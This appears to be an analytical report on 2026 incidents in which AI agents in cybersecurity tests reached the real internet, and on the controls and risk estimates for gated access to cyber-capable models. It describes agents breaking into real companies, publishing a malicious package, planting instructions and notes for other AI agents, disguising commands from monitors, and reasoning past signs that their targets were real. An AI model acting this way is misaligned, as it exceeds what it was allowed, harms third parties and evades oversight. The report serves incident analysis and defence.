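The security company Irregular had built the test environment. Claude's task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Both companies believed this, but a misunderstanding between them had left the internet connection open.

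In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in the simulated network and discovered a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It broke in and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. In a separate exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

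Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September, bringing the total to seven runs. The incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a group of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

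### AISI's test with internet access

AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that its agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. It ran the agents in virtual machines to protect its own systems. This worked, and AISI reports that no agent tried to break out. But the sandbox wasn't designed to stop agents from using the internet against other people.

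AISI ran 122 tests with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Besides the attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, agents sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate, along with directions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

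On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no monitor on the test itself. In its account, published on 4 August, AISI said it had found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that the outcome had depended more on vigilant people than on any technical barrier.

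### How often it happened

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of producing at least one incident:

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 ≈ 0.35

But the runs weren't independent. Four of the six came from one scenario, in which the same model found the same company with a similar name. Counting that scenario once reduces the chance to about 19%. Neither figure is a good forecast for another team, because the number of incidents could range from none on a properly sealed network to many if the team repeats a badly designed exercise with an open connection.

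The fourth incident doesn't improve the estimate. It came from transcripts outside the original 141,006, so dividing seven by that number would be wrong. Dividing by 481 million would be worse, since that search covered a lot of activity unrelated to hacking.

AISI's rate was far higher, at 10 runs in 122, or about one in 12. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one of the 10, in 35 attempts, which leaves nine for Mythos 5 in 43 attempts, or about 21%. These agents all had internet access and a hard task, and some used what earlier agents had left behind, so their runs weren't independent either. OpenAI's runs were the least independent, because one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others through the message board.

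### Which control would have held

The three organisations lost control of their agents in different ways, so no single repair would have worked for all of them.

| Test | What failed | What would have stopped it | What would not have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Unknown flaws in a package server that could reach the internet | Installing packages in advance and giving agents no route to the server | Installing every published security fix |
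| Anthropic's runs in Irregular's environment | An internet connection that both companies thought was closed | Testing the connection before each run, with outbound traffic denied by default | A stronger barrier between the sandbox and its host |
| AISI's runs | Permitted internet access with no enforced limit on its use | Installing tools in advance, or allowing only downloads from listed sites | A connection test, since AISI intended the connection to be open |

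OpenAI could also have put a separate firewall around the package server that let it contact only the registries it needed. The agents could still have taken over the server, but reaching Hugging Face from it would have been much harder.

A list of approved websites might not have been enough for AISI, because testers often download tools from GitHub, which is also where the agent submitted its malicious code. The network rule would have had to allow downloads from GitHub but block submissions to it.

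Stricter identity checks wouldn't have helped in any of these cases. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. These findings are reassuring for ordinary users but less so for approved penetration testers, whose access tier may loosen the classifiers for this kind of work.

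Anthropic also tested Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, which would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's work looked like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

A monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. For the research model, however, the monitor raised an alert only because the model's reasoning described the harm, and it flagged nothing when shown the actions alone. A provider would be safer running the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

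The transcript may also be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. The two groups may be counting different things, but either way, a customer should keep network records outside the sandbox.

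### Operational failure or model behaviour

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. Anthropic had told Claude that there was no internet access, so Claude may have been reasonable in treating the real systems as part of the exercise. Outside security experts also emphasised operational controls, according to *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026).

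By 31 August, Anthropic was giving more weight to the models' behaviour. It still blamed a failure of operational security, but it also identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic changed its view after rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. When given clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual tool results to copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident, so its behaviour is hard to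 explain as an honest mistake.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise gave it permission to attack. In reruns from the original transcript, it engaged with the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was long established barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was limited to reading. An explicit note from the user prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero.

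In July, Anthropic had found the research model's decision to stop somewhat encouraging. In reruns from the same point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original decision looked more like luck.

OpenAI also blames both the setup and the model. It says the incident combined impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. Its review found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating or for probing systems outside its task, and that such probing increased over one training run. AISI found that a faulty prompt had led some agents to think there was no legitimate solution, but others misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

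The operational explanation covers how Claude reached the internet, and Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. But that explanation doesn't adequately cover what Mythos 5 did afterwards. The reruns suggest that the false statement in the prompt wasn't the only problem, since correcting it wouldn't have been enough.

### What the testers changed

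Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models. When it resumed them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows.

By default, the tests should run in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's API, with the API keys kept outside the sandbox. The tester should verify this setup before every evaluation. This rule would have excluded both OpenAI's package server and Irregular's open connection. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester first have to work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

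Before testing begins, the model should try to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester should also confirm that the challenge has a solution. This helps with containment because agents in all three organisations' tests started looking elsewhere when they couldn't complete their task.

Every prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic asks testers to phrase the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes the claim false.

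A monitor that is given the scope should check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against it during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should end the run and alert a person.

For its own tests, Anthropic built a real-time escape detector, a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. This test was necessary but fairly easy, because Anthropic had built the monitors with those incidents in mind, and a new method of escape might look different.

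Anthropic also moved its high-risk security tests to stronger isolation. It searched recent internal tests of unreleased models and found that models had exploited several misconfigured sandboxes, though none of these cases had led to a break-in elsewhere. It has put a similar detector in some training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it.

OpenAI now requires microVMs in the research environment where the incident happened, and it has removed the package server. High-risk code must also pass through two independent layers of network restrictions. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. Under that rule, the people who investigated the 27 June alert would have had to justify letting the test continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted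 its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

AISI is adding detailed network controls to its security exercises, along with live monitoring and checks that the tasks are solvable. Testers will also have to justify internet access, which was previously the default.

### METR's reviews

METR and Redwood's investigation of the OpenAI incident was partly independent. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, although they used roughly $400,000 in free API credits. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning. This was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

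Their review didn't cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so the company's account is still the main source on why its staff missed the warnings.

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for a separate investigation of the Claude incidents. The agreement lasts eight weeks at first, can be extended, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers had employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems by mid-October. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which appeared on 20 October, is not part of that investigation. Its only source was Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and work on it began before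 Anthropic granted the wider access.

AISI also planned to have METR review its incident. METR also runs agents in its own tests, and it said in an update on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of those agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

### From test runs to vetted customers

Vetted customers' models usually still have some blocking classifiers, and OpenAI's research model was never for sale. Evaluators also run the same tasks thousands of times and may let a model work for longer than a commercial product would. These differences should make incidents less common among customers, so the one-in-23,500 figure shouldn't be applied to them.

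The instructions and software around the model also affect its behavior. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's production setup could cut attempts to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the rate with its simpler research prompts. But a customer who builds an agent through the API may write much simpler instructions than Codex's.

Newer models seem to behave better. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. In a separate set of ordinary programming tasks that couldn't be completed without crossing the sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. The automated tester in the capture-the-flag exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the 33% figure doesn't estimate how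 often customers will see such actions. These environments were also fake, and the models were correct when they concluded this.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. An approved penetration tester does tell it to, and may also leave it running overnight on a task that turns out to be impossible, perhaps because the client's server has gone down. In August, Anthropic said it was developing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which it said also ran without cyber safeguards.

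In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so didn't work. It eventually looked elsewhere and broke into another organisation's system. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. A firm that uses an agent for penetration tests should check that the agent can end a job by itself, and that doing so alerts a person.

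Customers may also find out about an incident much later than they expect. The Claude runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so live monitoring could have caught them. Instead, Anthropic found the April incident in July and the January one in August, by searching old transcripts. Under the 30-day retention rule for vetted users of Mythos, those transcripts would have been deleted by then unless they had already been flagged.

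## How far the controls together can bound harm

A sandbox with no network connection and a background check on a tester can both help prevent an attack on a hospital, but only the sandbox sets a hard limit. While it has no route out, nothing the model writes can reach the hospital, however skilled the model or malicious the user. The background check makes an attack less likely by keeping out some of the people who would have carried one out, but nobody knows in advance which ones it will miss.

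Even a hard limit holds only if somebody sets up the sandbox correctly and the software at its boundary has no flaw that the code inside can exploit. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) describes two such flaws in Wasmtime, which runs programs in a portable format called WebAssembly and is supposed to confine them. Malicious programs could have used either flaw to get out. One of the flaws affected only ARM processors, so a team that tested its sandbox on an Intel machine wouldn't have found it.

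The conditions are at least few enough to test. A team can try to open a connection from inside the sandbox and confirm that it fails, but it has no such test for a customer's intentions. Hard limits on the number of users and the length of access, such as a cap of 75 users or a key that expires after a week, hold regardless of what users intend. But they don't limit how much damage each user does in that time, which can be a lot even in a week.

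### What has to be true for gated access to work

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies looser safeguards for vetted users on the grounds that defenders need the most capable tools. This explains why an access programme is useful, but several other conditions must hold for it to be reasonably safe as well.

The controls can bound harm only if few approved users are malicious. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an estimate of how many are, and criminals have a strong reason to apply. Many people can also apply, since Anthropic accepts applications for Defense Access from individuals on its ordinary paid plans.

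How much a malicious user gains depends on the access tier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46, and with Red Team Access they blocked none. The model completed 34 tasks under Red Team Access, the same number as with no safeguards. A criminal with Defense Access would therefore have got little help with these tasks. The classifiers would not have stopped a criminal with Red Team Access, so preventing misuse depended almost entirely on the decision to approve the applicant.

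Isolation has to limit what the model's code can do. It works well when an honest user's agent does something unintended, but a dishonest firm that runs its own sandbox can connect it to the internet. A thief with a stolen login can avoid the sandbox by using a different machine, unless the provider accepts requests only from approved networks. The provider can be sure that isolation will hold against a malicious user only if the provider runs the code itself.

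Monitoring has to end misuse early. Providers can act quickly once they know about misuse, but they sometimes take months to notice it, and the alerts may go to the customer responsible.

The model's weights have to stay secure, though Anthropic doesn't claim that it could keep them from the most capable state hackers.

Finally, defenders have to gain more from the model than attackers do. When a developer repairs a flaw in a popular program, everyone who installs the update benefits. But an attacker who knows about the flaw can still use it against anyone who hasn't installed the update, so finding flaws isn't enough.

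### A rough estimate

A simple formula shows how much each control contributes to the total:

H = N·m·(T·c·A + I) + R·e·L + w·V

H is the expected harm in a year. One unit is the harm a malicious account could do in a day through its agent's actions if nothing restrained those actions. The values in the table are assumptions, chosen to make the terms easy to compare.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value | What mainly changes it |
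|---|---|---|---|
| N | Approved accounts | 10,000 | The size of the programme |
| m | Share of accounts that are malicious or compromised | 0.001 | Vetting and login security |
| T | Days until the provider revokes a bad account | 5 | Monitoring |
| c | Share of harmful actions that isolation leaves possible | 0.1 | Sandboxes and network rules |
| A | Harm per day through actions, without isolation | 1 | The safeguards the tier leaves on |
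| I | Harm through information, per bad account | 2 | The safeguards the tier leaves on |
| R | Runs by honest users | 1,000,000 | How much customers use the model |
| e | Chance that a run leaves its scope and does harm | 0.00001 | Sandboxes, network rules and the model's training |
| L | Loss from each such run | 0.5 | What the agent can reach |
| w | Chance that someone steals the weights | 0.001 | Weight security |
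| V | Cost of a theft | 100,000 | How far the model surpasses those already available |

With these values, ten accounts are bad. Each does 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.5 units of harm through actions and 2 through information, so the ten together do 25. Honest users have ten accidents that each do 0.5 units of harm, which adds 5. The risk of theft adds 0.001 × 100,000 = 100, and the total is 130.

If better monitoring lets the provider revoke bad accounts after one day instead of five, harm through actions falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per account, but total harm falls only from 130 to 126. Even a perfect sandbox, with c and e both at zero, would lower the total only to 120. Of that, 20 units come from information and 100 from theft of the weights. A sandbox can't reduce either, because the user reads the information in the model's answer and the thief runs the weights on other machines.

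Halving the chance of theft would prevent 50 units of harm. Halving the share of bad accounts would prevent 12.5, about three times as much as the faster revocation, and a basic ID check costs only around two dollars.

These comparisons measure improvements to controls that already work fairly well, so they don't show that the provider could do without a sandbox. Accidents add only 5 units of harm because the estimate assumes that one run in 100,000 goes wrong. In AISI's tests with open internet access, about one run in 12 included an unsanctioned action. If honest users' runs went wrong that often, and each accident caused 0.5 units of harm, accidents would add about 41,000 units. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so 0.5 is probably too high for a typical case, but even a hundredth of that would add about 410 units, more than three times the original total.

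The value for c may be too optimistic. If all ten bad users control their own sandboxes, c is 1 for them and the total rises to 175.

The formula may also understate the benefit of fast revocation, because it assumes that a bad user gets all the useful information before the provider reacts. If the user instead gathers 0.4 units' worth a day, cutting T from five days to one lowers the total to 110. An attacker who expects to lose the account would presumably ask for the most valuable exploits first, so the actual reduction is probably between 4 and 20 units.

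The largest term, theft, is also the least certain. If the chance of theft is one in 10,000, the total falls from 130 units to 40, and the bad accounts contribute most of it. Because of this uncertainty, the estimate can't establish that 130 units is an acceptable amount of harm, though it can help a provider compare two ways of spending its security budget. Similarly, attacking a model's safeguards can show how hard they are to get past, but Shah and colleagues say more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

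### When one cause defeats several controls

Anthropic describes Fable 5's safety mechanisms as individually imperfect but very difficult to defeat in combination. If three controls fail independently, each once in 100 attempts, an attacker gets past all three about once in a million attempts. But if a single cause disables all three once in 1,000 attempts, the attacker succeeds about a thousand times as often, and a fourth control with the same weakness wouldn't help.

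In access programmes for vetted users, several kinds of failure can defeat more than one control at once. A customer may run the sandbox, configure the firewall and review the alerts, so a dishonest one can defeat all three. In tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, one misunderstanding left the network open and also led Anthropic to tell Claude that it had no internet access. Someone who steals the weights bypasses the vetting, the classifiers and the monitoring.

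Accidents can also share a cause. Thousands of customers may use the same sandbox software, and a flaw in it would expose all of them in the same week. An average of ten accidents a year could then mean none for nine years and a hundred in one week of the tenth. A security team that can investigate ten accidents a year might not cope with that.

Shah and colleagues recommend separating the people who attack the safeguards from those who build them, so that the two groups are less likely to overlook the same problem. They also suggest giving the attackers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real criminals might put in much more effort than they would. A testing firm can do something similar on a small scale by having a colleague who didn't write the firewall rules try to get round them.

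### Harm that nobody can reverse

The formula treats a hundred small losses as equivalent to one large one and doesn't account for whether a loss can be reversed. A hospital can't undo the theft of its patients' records the way a company can restore a damaged database from a backup.

Averages are particularly misleading for theft. The estimate is 100 units of harm a year, but the harm would be zero in almost every year and 100,000 units in a very bad one. A provider that could survive many losses of 100 units might not survive a single loss of 100,000, and some of the people affected might not either. It therefore makes sense to spend more on preventing theft than the average would justify, and to prefer hard limits, such as a cap on outgoing data, to controls that only make theft less likely.

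### When a new model makes old tests obsolete

The values of c and e depend on the model, so a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain the next one. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased research model helped to build. One ran code through the Chrome browser after a single click by the victim. Another ran code on Linux without any action by the victim, and a third got past Android's lock screen. These attacks did not test sandboxes for AI agents, but a browser must also run untrusted code without letting it take over the computer, and Chrome's developers have worked on that problem for many years.

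Claude models have also found flaws in the software that sandboxes depend on. Anthropic's public list (2026) includes a high-severity flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, that could let code inside a microVM interfere with the host's memory. It also includes a medium-severity flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, and two high-severity flaws in the Linux kernel that could give an ordinary program greater privileges. The kernel flaws matter most for process sandboxes and ordinary containers, which share the host's kernel.

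A more capable model can also make sandboxes stronger, because developers can repair the flaws it finds. But a sandbox improves only after its operator installs the repair, which for some products has taken more than a year.

Suppose a new model raises the chance of a harmful accident from one run in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Accidents would then add 500 units of harm instead of 5, even though no customer had changed anything. The provider should therefore repeat its escape tests with each new model before giving customers access.

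### Why biology is harder to bound

In biology, nearly all the harm is in I, because the danger comes mostly from what a person learns.

Suppose a bad account in a biology programme could do 2,000 units of harm through information instead of 2. Ten such accounts would do about 20,000 units. A perfect sandbox would prevent only 5 units, and revoking the accounts sooner would prevent little if the users had already copied what they needed. To bring the harm from bad accounts back to 25 units by vetting alone, the provider would have to keep them to about one in 800,000 accounts, and no ID check or professional certificate is that reliable.

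The figure of 2,000 is invented. An attacker would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill, which makes success less likely than in computer crime, where a laptop may be enough. But the worst possible harm is much greater and spreads without further effort from the attacker.

Recovery is also slower in biology than in software. Anthropic reports that serious software flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and a computer's owner can install a patch in minutes. A new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute.

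A biology programme therefore has to stay small and keep its filters on for the most dangerous subjects, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's roughly do.

### If anyone can download a similar model

One objection is that these controls achieve little. If a criminal can download a model with similar capabilities and remove its refusals, vetting the users of a hosted model only obstructs honest people.

The June dispute over Fable 5 is some evidence for this. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit demonstration, can be downloaded. The security writer Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling it "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

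Schneier's claim is hard to reconcile with the test results from the spring. According to Anthropic, AISI, a government body with no product to sell, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks. Mozilla found 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, though the model may not account for the whole difference because the browser versions also differed.

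The Kimi result is also limited to routine defensive work that Anthropic's filters blocked only as a precaution. A model that can reproduce one simple exploit can't necessarily combine several flaws into an attack on a browser.

The gated model should be compared with the best model a criminal can already get. Anthropic proposed a measure of this kind, called capability gain, for judging jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores low if weaker, widely available tools can achieve the same result, and high if it would significantly speed up even an expert. The same measure works for an access programme. If criminals could already do three-quarters of the harm with a downloadable model, only the remaining quarter should count against the programme. A, I and V would each fall by three-quarters, and the estimate would drop from 130 units to about 36. The 5 units from accidents would stay the same, because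 an honest user's agent can still make harmful mistakes whatever models criminals use.

The benefit of gating shrinks at the same time. Suppose the provider gave the same access to a million accounts without vetting them, and one in 1,000 was still bad. Those accounts would do 2,500 units of harm instead of 25. If a downloadable model were three-quarters as dangerous, they would do 625 units of extra harm without gating and about 6 with it. Gating would still prevent most of the extra harm, but there would be only a quarter as much to prevent. Once a downloadable model became equally dangerous, gating would prevent almost no harm.

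The best reply to the objection is that gating gives defenders time. Anthropic expected from the start that other developers would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and it gave defenders early access so that they could repair important software first. If downloadable models take six months to catch up, defenders have six months to find flaws more easily than most criminals can. Whether gating is worthwhile depends on how many flaws they fix in that time.

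### Flaws found and flaws fixed

According to Anthropic figures reported by The Hacker News, Project Glasswing's members verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic had verified another 5,500 by October through its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical severity. Anthropic says this is probably an undercount because only some of the members answered its survey, and it expects, by its own extrapolation, that the true impact is at least five times higher.

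These figures don't show how many flaws the members repaired. The best public data on repairs comes from Anthropic's work on open-source software. The table combines Anthropic's November figures with its May figures, preserved in a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
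| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled. Some recent reports are too new for a patch to be expected, since maintainers normally have 90 days. Still, the maintainers, many of them volunteers, clearly can't keep up, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't count installations.

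VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 629 on the summary page. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain unfixed. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) had noted a similar mismatch in September, when the figures were 202 and 421. VulnCheck sells vulnerability information, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the discrepancy is in Anthropic's published records.

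Many of the flaws may also matter less than the totals suggest. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Garrity also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

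VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be partly right, but the number would also be low if maintainers had repaired the important flaws in time, which was the programme's aim, so the count doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated.

Repairs go much better when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws it found. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies mostly repairing their own software. But those customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available, so their repairs don't count as a benefit of gated access.

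Anthropic now accepts that finding flaws isn't the main difficulty. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Separately, Anthropic has committed $35 million in credits to groups that patch open-source software or automate parts of that work. Automation should help with the backlog. However, The Hacker News cites research by 1Password and Veracode showing that patches written by AI can introduce new flaws, so somebody still has to check them.
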